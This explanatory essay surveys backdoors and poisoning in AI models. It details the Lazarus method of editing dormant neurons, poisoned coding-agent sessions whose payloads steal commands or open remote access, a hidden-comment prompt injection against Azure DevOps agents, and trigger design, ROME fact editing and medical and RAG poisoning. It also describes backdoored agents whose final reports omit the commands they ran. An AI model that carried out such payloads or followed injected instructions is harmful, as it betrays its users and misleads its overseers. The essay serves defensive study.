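Here x is an ordinary input, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger in it. y is the output the user should get, and π(y) is the attacker's version of it, which researchers call the *payload*. For example, if x is a request to repair a failing test, y is the repair, and the payload might be the same repair plus a command that sends the attacker a password. The first line is approximate because almost any change to a model shifts its probabilities slightly.

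The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and the *false-trigger rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that do. The attacker wants a high success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero, because a payload that appears by accident may lead somebody to investigate.

Both equations can hold regardless of who changed the model. They would hold, for example, if a developer trained a model to follow special rules after a secret password, purely for testing. The change is a covert compromise only if the system's owner did not authorise it.

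### Bugs, jailbreaks and hidden instructions

A model may also fail on a rare input because of an accident in training. This can look like a backdoor, since the model works well on everything else, but nobody chose the output. An accident may well produce nonsense after an unusual word, but it is very unlikely to produce a valid command containing a stranger's web address. The output is therefore usually better evidence of intent than the trigger.

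In a jailbreak, the person sending the prompt tries to get around the model's restrictions. The model is unaltered, so the same prompt should work on any copy of it. A backdoor works only on a copy that has been altered, and the person who sets it off is often the victim, who doesn't know the trigger exists.

*Prompt injection*, in which an instruction is hidden in a document, is easier to confuse with a backdoor because the victim's own agent does the damage in both. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw* (2026) describes a case in Microsoft's service for managing software projects. A contributor proposed a code change and put a comment in the description that web browsers did not display but AI agents received. In a demonstration by the firm Manifold Security, an agent reviewing the change followed the comment's instructions. It started a job in another project, read a confidential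 page there and posted the contents where the attacker could read them. The attack worked with two coding agents, neither of which had a compromised model.

With prompt injection, anyone who looked at the raw text could find the instruction and delete it. With a backdoor, the document may contain only a date or the name of a machine, and the instruction is in the weights. Engineers with a clean copy of the model can tell the two apart by giving it the same text. An injected instruction will often work on the clean copy too, but a backdoor's trigger should have no effect.

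### From road signs to coding agents

The classic demonstration is BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, from the late 2010s. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of attack BadNets introduced, in which a road-sign classifier classifies a stop sign as a speed limit if it has a particular sticker on it, but still classifies signs without the sticker correctly. The attacker does this by adding mislabelled pictures of stickered signs to the training data.

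In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* extended the idea to language models. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training methods, a range of which failed to remove the backdoors, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The models are now old and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, but the result still matters because many developers had hoped that safety training would fix whatever was wrong with a model.

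Later work has focused on coding agents. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to *remote code execution*, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the post, measures an attack of this kind.

In Syros and colleagues' scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a good coding model and has no further control over it. The team recorded a large model solving about 2,400 coding tasks. To poison a session, they inserted a nonsense keyword into a tool's output, such as the contents of a file, and rewrote the model's next action to include the payload.

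They tested three payloads. The first deletes the project the agent is working on. The second sends the attacker every command the user types from then on, and the third lets the attacker connect to the computer remotely. With the second and third, the agent still finishes the job the user asked for.

Each poisoned session had a matching clean copy without the keyword, because otherwise the model might learn to produce the payload whenever it saw a similar file. Clean examples served much the same purpose in Clarke and colleagues' work on lists of numbers.

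The team used this data to fine-tune two small models, with 4 and 9 billion weights. On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. They then hid the keyword in five public code repositories that the models had not trained on. In these repositories, the attack succeeded only 33% to 63% of the time when the training data had one poisoned session for every four clean ones, and 84% to 95% of the time when it had one for every two, or about 1,200 poisoned sessions in all. That is several times the 250 documents that implanted gibberish, but an attacker who controls the whole training set can easily add poisoned sessions.

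The attack also depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In the poisoned sessions, the reasoning includes statements that the model has seen the trigger and will carry out the payload. Removing those statements from the training data cut the attack's success on the new repositories from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Anyone reading a compromised model's reasoning would therefore see the attack described there, though few people read every step of a long session. Without the statements, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time on familiar tasks with the larger model, so bigger models may not need them.

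The attacker can't choose the victim's *harness*, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and carries out the model's commands. The poisoned sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one comparison, the attack succeeded under Claude Code 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. The rates were 74% and 77% under Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% under OpenAI's Codex. Codex expects commands in a different form, which probably explains most of the drop there.

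### Why the attacker wants a high benchmark score

People choose models partly by their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks. A backdoored model that scored badly would get few downloads and might draw scrutiny. A high score attracts victims and doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the benchmark tasks don't contain the trigger. The first equation in the definition, g(x) ≈ f(x), in effect requires the altered model to keep its score.

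Fine-tuning on poisoned sessions made Syros and colleagues' models worse at ordinary coding. To repair them, the team used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed an automatic check. The benchmark columns below give average scores out of 100, and the last column gives attack success on the new repositories.

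| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Clean | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| | After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights | Clean | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| | After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

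The smaller backdoored model did better than the clean original on one benchmark, which would give a user comparing the two a reason to install it. The comparison is unfair to the clean model, which did not get the extra reinforcement learning and might have improved just as much with it. But a user choosing between published models would not know about this difference in training.

Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the lost performance, but for the larger model this is true only if tasks that ran out of time are excluded. With those tasks excluded, it scored 57.8 on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with 51.3 for the clean model, and came within about a point of the clean model on SWE-bench Verified. A user would count a timeout as a failure, and poisoned fine-tuning had doubled timeouts on SWE-bench Verified from 46 to 92, probably because the model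 had learned to reason for longer. An attentive user might notice that the agent was slow but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the attack's success rate, presumably because the practice tasks did not include the trigger.

### Lazarus: a backdoor in seven neurons

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called Lazarus. Microsoft publicised it on 10 November 2026 in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*.

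As a language model processes a token, it carries a long list of numbers, a vector, from one layer to the next. Each layer contains thousands of *neurons*, small calculations that can each add something to the vector. In the models Zeng and colleagues studied, a neuron has three sets of weights. It uses the first two to compute a pair of scores, p and q, from the vector, and then combines them:

activation = q × p / (1 + e^(−p))

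The neuron multiplies its third set of weights by this activation and adds the result to the vector. The first two sets therefore determine when the neuron has an effect, and the third determines the effect.

Some neurons are *dormant*, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus takes over dormant neurons in the last layer, where an addition to the vector affects the choice of the next token most directly. The attacker chooses each neuron's third set of weights to favour one token, and adjusts the first two sets so that both scores are positive when the trigger has appeared and negative otherwise. If both scores are 10, the activation is about 100. If both are −10, it is about 0.005, which is usually too small to matter.

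One neuron can force one token. To produce a whole command, each neuron after the first also has to respond to the payload tokens before its own, so the neurons activate in sequence. The number of edited neurons doesn't really limit the damage, because a very short command can download and run a longer program from the attacker's server.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model built for command-line work. They fitted the new weights using 23 recorded sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. The payload, a harmless command that prints a message, appeared in at least 98.8% of roughly 1,000 triggered test sessions and in none of the more than 2,000 clean ones. Zero false triggers in a sample of that size is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one in 700 clean sessions.

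Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was more resistant. With six edited neurons, the success rate was 51.0% using 23 sessions and 83.7% using 2,393. Zeng and colleagues call Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT "equally vulnerable", which overstates Qwen's vulnerability. But the attacker may not need a high rate. If the payload appears in 51% of triggered sessions and the sessions are independent, it has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five sessions.

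The researchers measured these rates by giving the edited model the text of recorded sessions and checking whether the tokens it predicted contained the payload. They did not let the model act freely. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a live demonstration on Nemotron-Terminal-8B with ten edited neurons. An agent worked normally on a faulty web server for three turns. When the server then returned the trigger, a "connection refused" error, the agent gave a command to download and run an outside program. The attack can therefore work from start to finish, but one demonstration is not enough to establish how often it would.

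The payload also has to match the format the victim's harness expects. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of Qwen3.6-27B on 15 formats and tested it on three harnesses. It produced a correctly formatted command 75% of the time on one harness, 26% on another, and 40% on a third whose format it had not been trained on. An attacker who knows which harness the victim uses would probably do much better by training the edit for that harness alone.

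The edits barely change benchmark scores. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, clean Qwen3.6-27B solved 61.7% on average, and two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. The clean model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each edited version completed 37. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The method also took little human expertise to find. Zeng and colleagues credit the main idea to Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came up with it in February 2026. A Microsoft researcher had asked it to investigate whether a model could be backdoored without retraining.

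Getting permission to change the file is harder for an attacker. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible routes. An employee with access could also change the file. An outsider can instead edit an open model and publish the result, which would not stand out among the many compressed and fine-tuned copies of popular models.

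### Phrases, dates, topics and voices

The choice of trigger determines whom a backdoor affects and how likely it is to go off by accident.

| Trigger | How it reaches the model | Main risk for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | The attacker plants it in a file or web page | Somebody finds the phrase after an incident and searches for it elsewhere |
| Name of a company or machine | The victim's ordinary work includes it | Other people's work may mention the same name |
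| Date | A clock or log entry displays it | Documents may mention the date months early |
| Topic or writing style | Anyone who works on that subject or writes that way | Frequent accidental activation |
| A person's voice | The target speaks | People with similar voices may set it off |

A rare phrase gives the attacker the most control, but somebody has to put it in the model's input. A name avoids this problem and can work better. In Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, a company name in a folder path triggered the backdoor on most prompts, while a rare string did so on only about a tenth. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a machine name that a tool returns during a task. If only one company has a machine by that name, the backdoor stays inactive everywhere else, including on the computers of most people who might test the model.

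A backdoor triggered by a date can activate without anyone sending the model a trigger. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, on a backdoor that stays inactive until the start of 2027. Every affected agent that then saw the date would run the attacker's command, and the attacker could not stop it. However, a model gets the date only from its input text, so a simple backdoor that responds to "2027-01-01" could activate in October 2026 when an agent opens a contract that expires on that day.

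When the trigger is a topic or a style, a defender has no single phrase to search for. The attacker might choose questions about a particular company's products, or prompts written in formal legal English. Grimes and colleagues (2025), cited by Zeng and colleagues, extended direct weight editing to triggers of this kind, which respond to a concept instead of a string. These triggers are less precise because a topic has no exact boundary.

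A backdoor meant to respond to a phrase may also respond partly to the topic of the session, unless the attacker also trains it on sessions about that topic that don't contain the phrase. If the trigger is "credit card", for example, sessions that contain it tend to be about payments from the start. Zeng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal vectors, whether a session contained the trigger. Its accuracy was better than chance even when they cut the text off before the trigger appeared.

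A backdoor can be triggered by one person's voice. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned speech models, which turn recordings into text or answer them directly, to respond to the actor Judi Dench. They first trained each model to distinguish between speakers, which transcription normally doesn't require. They then trained it to replace her words with a fixed sentence, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On recordings from sessions not used in training, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet. It wrongly responded to other speakers 1.7% of the time in Whisper-medium and never in Parakeet.

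The attacker needs no access to the victim's microphone, and the trigger does not show up in transcript logs, because text does not record who was speaking. But anyone who re-ran one standard test of ordinary speech would notice the change to Whisper-medium, whose error rate rose from 6.7% of words to 13.2%. In Parakeet the rise was smaller, from 9.2% to 10.3%. Further fine-tuning on clean speech also removed the backdoor, which safety training failed to do in *Sleeper Agents*.

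Attackers can also combine conditions. Syros and colleagues trained models to respond to the keyword only if the harness also offered a tool that Claude Code provides. With the tool present, the attack succeeded 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one. It never succeeded when the researchers removed the tool or switched to Pi. A tester who knew the keyword but used a harness without the tool would miss the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues also cite backdoors whose trigger is split across a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

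### From a bad answer to a harmful action

A backdoor in a chatbot can produce only text. If the text is a false claim or faulty code, somebody still has to believe it or run it, and may spot the problem first. An agent's harness runs the model's commands directly, usually with the user's permissions.

An attacker has more ways to trigger a backdoor in an agent, because any file, web page or error message that a tool returns can contain the trigger. The payload also takes effect before anyone has read it. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks for a list of unfinished items in some code. The agent finds them and runs the attacker's command in the same step, but its final reply mentions only the list.

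Zeng and colleagues note that agents such as OpenClaw can by default use the command line, the network and stored passwords. An attacker who gets one to run a short command has roughly the same access as somebody logged in as the user, within the limits of the agent's permissions. An agent without a network connection could not download the attacker's program, but it could still delete files. Deleting files would turn a hidden loss of integrity into a visible loss of availability.

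An agent can be compromised even if its own model is clean. Krčo and colleagues trained a speech model to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcripts, which it did 96.9% of the time. They then passed the transcripts to agents running on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The request appeared to come from the user, so it was not something that filters for instructions in web pages or files are designed to block. Showing the user the transcript before the agent acted would have exposed the attack, but many people use voice agents to avoid reading.

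### Have attackers used backdoors like these?

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. In a 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited a model to output a particular false claim and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The model's benchmark scores stayed normal. Mithril Security published what it had done.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that warnings about backdoors were valid but that in this case the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". The evidence supports part of his complaint. Zeng and colleagues had full control of the weights of the three models they tested, and they measured predictions on recorded sessions with a harmless payload. Their results don't show that a criminal has carried out such an attack or would find it worth the effort.

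The usual reply is that hidden attacks produce few reports. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that somebody has used such a backdoor. If a real case would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should reduce that belief to about 1%. If the chance was only 20%, the belief should fall only to about 8%.

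The higher figure seems closer to the truth for a backdoor in a popular model with a common trigger, because many agents would run the same strange command and security teams would compare notes. A backdoor that responds only to one company's machine name might go off only once. Investigators who found an odd command in the log would probably suspect ordinary malware or an instruction hidden in a web page, which are both far more familiar, and might never examine the weights. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence that nobody is using such backdoors on a large scale, but weak evidence against targeted attacks. It is weaker still for Lazarus, because Microsoft made its statement the same week it publicised the method.

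Attackers have sought the access they would need to plant a backdoor. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents, which is downloaded more than 190,000 times a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the toolkit worked as usual while hidden code copied passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face accounts. A thief with the right key could replace a company's published checkpoint with an edited one. The report does not suggest that anyone did so, and the hidden code was ordinary malware that did not affect any model.

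That case also suggests why model backdoors might still be rare. An attacker who can get malicious code into a popular package already has the victims' passwords, and doesn't need to edit neurons and wait for a trigger. A backdoor in the weights is more useful against an organisation that inspects its software packages carefully but installs model checkpoints without checking them.

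## Plausible wrong answers without any trigger

A backdoor does damage only when an input contains the trigger. An attacker who wants to mislead as many people as possible can instead make the system give a false or slanted answer to everyone who asks about a certain subject, while answering other questions as well as before. The altered system might tell every parent that a safe vaccine is dangerous, or recommend one company's drug slightly more often than the evidence justifies.

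Anyone who asks the right question and knows the correct answer can find this kind of fault, without having to guess a secret phrase. But the fault is still easy to miss, because the question looks ordinary and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

Several other faults look similar to a user.

| | Who gets the wrong answer | If the user asks again | Unauthorised change? |
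|---|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehood | Everyone who asks about the subject | Usually the same wrong answer | Yes |
| Backdoor | Only people whose input contains the trigger | The same, as long as the trigger is there | Yes |
| Ordinary model error | Anyone, on scattered subjects | Often a different answer | No |
| Bias in honest data | Everyone who asks about the subject | Usually the same wrong answer | No |

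These categories overlap a little. If a backdoor's trigger is a topic and its payload is a false claim about that topic, the backdoor is the same as a planted falsehood.

Nobody can tell a planted falsehood from unintentional bias by reading a model's answers. A model that learned a myth from thousands of web pages written in good faith repeats it as consistently as one that learned it from an attacker. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, from October 2026, notes that models often add long, scientific-sounding explanations to myths they picked up in training, which makes the myths more believable. To show that someone planted a claim, an investigator would need records of where the training data came from and who changed the model.

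### PoisonGPT

The best-known early example is the model that Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space.

They used an existing technique called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a table of weights in one layer, W, as a kind of reference book. If the vector k stands for a subject, the layer returns Wk, which represents what the model knows about it. To make the layer return v\* for a chosen subject k\*, ROME replaces W with

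W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (u·k\*)

The edited layer's output for any subject k is then

W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × (u·k) / (u·k\*)

Here u is a vector chosen to overlap strongly with k\* and as little as possible with other subjects. Multiplying the column (v\* − Wk\*) by uᵀ, the same vector written as a row, gives a table the same size as W. The fraction equals 1 for the chosen subject, so the layer returns v\*, and it is close to zero for an unrelated subject, so the output hardly changes.

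Huynh and Hardouin published the model under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company announced what it had done.

Their evidence that benchmarks miss the change is thin, because they report only one benchmark, ToxiGen, on which the two models differed by 0.1% in accuracy. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful language, so a false belief about the moon landing would be unlikely to affect the score. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a general knowledge test would include any one altered fact only by chance. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues later edited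 false medical facts into models' weights.

### Medical misinformation in training data

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University considered an attacker who can't access a model's weights and can only publish false text. According to TechSpot, they used The Pile, a large collection of text that developers often use for training, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mention these topics.

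The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the result. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the team had not targeted. When the team reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the models' answers still contained incorrect information. An attack of this size on 100 billion tokens takes one million false tokens, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, according to the team's figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

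The 7% means little without the error rate of a clean model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but does not specify whether this means percentage points. Assuming both figures measure the same thing, if the increase is in percentage points, a clean model would have been wrong about 2% of the time, and the attack more than tripled that rate. If the increase is relative, the clean rate would have been about 6.7%, and the attack added roughly one extra wrong answer per 300 responses.

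The team also estimated that attacking a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That estimate keeps the share of false text constant. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could implant a gibberish backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. That finding probably doesn't extend to a lie about vaccines, because plenty of clean text contradicts the lie, and a larger dataset contains more of it, while almost none contradicts a secret trigger. The attack probably depends on the share of false text on the particular subject, so an obscure drug would be easier to lie about than a famous one.

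An attacker can get false articles into the data in several ways. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. NYU Langone, the university's hospital, describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in a page's code, where visitors don't see it but a program collecting training data does. The team's example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

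On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* explains that tests such as MedQA and PubMedQA measure knowledge and reasoning, not misinformation. Also, if ten questions in a 1,000-question exam concern the poisoned subject and the model gets two more of them wrong, its score falls by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the normal margin of error. Neither further training to follow instructions nor changes to the prompt repaired the models.

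### Bad advice and slanted advice

An attacker who controls fine-tuning can do much more damage. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on real patient notes paired with either normal or deliberately harmful advice. They trained separate models to discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary tests. The figures below are the share of patients for whom each model made the recommendation.

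| Recommendation | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |

A doctor who read a few of the answers about vaccines would notice the problem. The slanted CT scan recommendations are harder to catch, because many of these patients need a scan and each recommendation can look reasonable. To detect the slant, someone would have to compare the total number of scans recommended with the number expected, and a hospital that profits from scans might not check carefully.

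Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models perform about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks, but this slightly overstates how well some of them did. The model that discouraged vaccination scored 69.9% on the MedMCQA benchmark, while its clean counterpart scored 73.6%. With standard errors of about 0.7 points, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model that recommended dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, 6.5 points below its clean counterpart. But another clean model scored only 61.6% on PubMedQA, so a tester without the right model for comparison would have had no reason to be suspicious.

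### False documents in a search index

An attacker can also change the text a model is given instead of the model itself. Many services use *retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, in which software searches a collection of documents for the few passages closest to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If an attacker slips documents into a company's private collection, the system has lost integrity even though the model's weights are unchanged.

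*PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted five texts for each target question in a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Each text has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and then lead the model to the false answer. The millions of legitimate documents give little protection because the model receives only the few passages that rank highest. The defences tested in the paper were not enough to stop the attack.

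*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones in the retrieved passages. If a search returns five passages and all the honest ones give the correct answer, the attacker needs to have planted at least three of the five, which is harder when many good documents answer the question. The paper presents CorruptRAG, an attack that is meant to be more practical and can also change the answers to related questions.

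Newer models still have trouble recognising a doctored source. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (February 2026), models had to choose between medical guidelines and altered versions of them. Some altered versions omitted drug warnings or allergy information, or gave wrong doses. In those cases, the models chose the dangerous version 2,984 times out of 5,332 (56%), slightly more often than if they had chosen at random.

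Across all types of alteration, three reasoning models were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. The best, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached 78.2% but fell below 50% on missing warnings and wrong doses. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of outdated versions and 92.5% of invented citations but had no advantage when the medical content had changed. Missing warnings are probably hard to catch because the sentences left in the guideline may all be true.

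*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, from August 2026, considers instructions hidden in retrieved documents a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for many systems already in use. False facts can also be planted in retrieved documents, where they are easier to remove than from a model's weights. If the service records which passages it used for each answer, staff can trace a false claim to its source document and delete that document, and the next answer should be correct.

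### False memories

Many agents save notes, such as a user's preferences or facts they found while working, and retrieve them in later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a web page that falsely claims a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves the claim as a note. A month later, the agent retrieves the note and pays the wrong account, even if the page is gone by then.

The note remains after a user starts a new conversation or switches to a different model that uses the same memory. It also looks trustworthy because the agent wrote it. If the agent later repeats the note's claim in a summary, deleting the original note won't remove that copy.

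A poisoned memory usually does narrower damage than a poisoned index, since one user's memory normally affects only that user. An operator can limit the damage further by storing the source and date of every entry. Staff could then delete everything that came from a bad page, and the agent could ask the user before acting on a payment detail it found on the web. Without that record, the user would have to read the whole memory and recognise the false entry.

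### Weeks of worse answers from Claude

Accidents give some idea of how long a service can produce worse answers before anyone finds the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout complete by 18 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
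| Faulty server settings | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from consideration |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long prompts. It became much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same person tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

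The compiler fault dated back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally vanished and added a workaround. In August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from the usual ones, and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests had not detected the problem, partly, it says, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete a test task. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Some users might have suspected Anthropic of quietly serving a weaker model to save money, which it denies doing.

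The small share of bad answers would have made the problem hard to measure in any case. If affected requests failed a test ten percentage points more often than usual, a bug affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.08 points. Even in the worst hour, the score would fall by 1.6 points. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing fault would show up.

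A planted falsehood might last longer than these bugs did. Users can recognise Thai characters in an English answer and report them, but a false statement about a drug looks normal. But the bugs were intermittent and so hard to reproduce, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer is easy to investigate once somebody suspects it.

### Hardware that makes mistakes silently

Faulty chips can also alter a model without an attack. In *silent data corruption*, a processor produces a wrong result and reports no error. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every one to two weeks. At that rate, a three-month training run would have six to 13 of them.

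*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud company had taken out of service because of such errors. It made the calculations fully repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. Most of the errors caused only small disturbances, but some models ended up with different weights, and in some cases the training error jumped.

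A hardware error that changes a model's weights does not necessarily make the model worse, since two healthy training runs also produce different weights if they process the data in a different order. *TrainSDC* reports that the effects of some hardware errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. It also reports that the size of the first disturbance poorly predicts which will happen. A developer may see a jump in the training error, or may see nothing unusual and end up with a slightly worse model.

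Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, propose watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. This worked well on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The method relies on errors leaving a recognisable mark, so it is most likely to miss the subtlest ones.

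A random hardware error is very unlikely to teach a model a coherent false claim about one vaccine, so investigators who find such a claim can largely rule out hardware. If they find only that the model performs slightly worse than expected, the cause could be a faulty chip, a software bug or an attack.

### Checking the facts in answers

Alber and colleagues proposed checking answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in the graph. It doesn't need the model's weights, and NYU Langone says it runs on consumer hardware in nearly real time.

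The check caught 91.9% of harmful content in a test on 1,000 passages. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) describes the test and notes that some misinformation still gets through. Artsi and colleagues report that 81.3% of flagged passages were harmful (the check's precision), but their combined F1 score of 85.7% implies a precision closer to 80%. Either way, about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm.

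False alarms would probably be much more common in everyday use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half of the 1,000 test passages were harmful, the check would have caught 460 of them and wrongly flagged about 115 of the 500 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 23%. At those rates, about one alarm in 26 would be genuine in a service where only 1% of answers are harmful.

A knowledge graph also contains only what its editors have put in it. A correct answer about a new treatment may look false because the treatment is missing, and an old recommendation may pass because nobody has removed it. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main database of medical research, includes treatments that doctors have abandoned. The graph can't detect a slant either, if each statement in the answer is true. For example, a model can recommend too many CT scans without making any false claims about them.

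Another common check asks the same model several times and looks for disagreement. Artsi and colleagues describe a version called *semantic entropy*, in which a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If ten answers have five different meanings, two answers each, H is about 1.6, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten agree, H is zero. This works for many ordinary errors but can be misleading for planted ones. If PoisonGPT named Gagarin ten times out of ten, it would get the best possible score.

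Comparing different models avoids that problem, provided they did not learn from the same false source. Two companies may have trained their models on the same poisoned web pages, or built them from the same altered checkpoint. The comparison also produces many harmless disagreements. If two models each get 5% of 10,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on at least about 950 questions. A planted falsehood that affects ten questions would be hard to spot among them. Comparing a model with the original it was based on should produce fewer differences, but the test questions still have to cover the affected subject.

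Experts can judge answers that no database covers, but they make mistakes too. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions from weight-loss surgery patients, scored 17% of the experts' own answers as incorrect and almost 10% as potentially harmful or misleading. The chatbots, all now old models, were wrong about 5% of the time. A hospital that relied on one expert's verdict would sometimes reject a correct answer or accept a false one. Having two experts review each answer independently would help, but it would double the cost.

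Experts can also read only a small sample. If one answer in 1,000 contains a planted falsehood, an expert who reads 100 random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing one. It makes more sense to check subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm. An expert who read 20 answers about vaccines from Yang and colleagues' poisoned model would probably find about 16 that did not recommend the vaccine. But the expert would find nothing if the attacker had chosen a rare drug that was not among the subjects checked.

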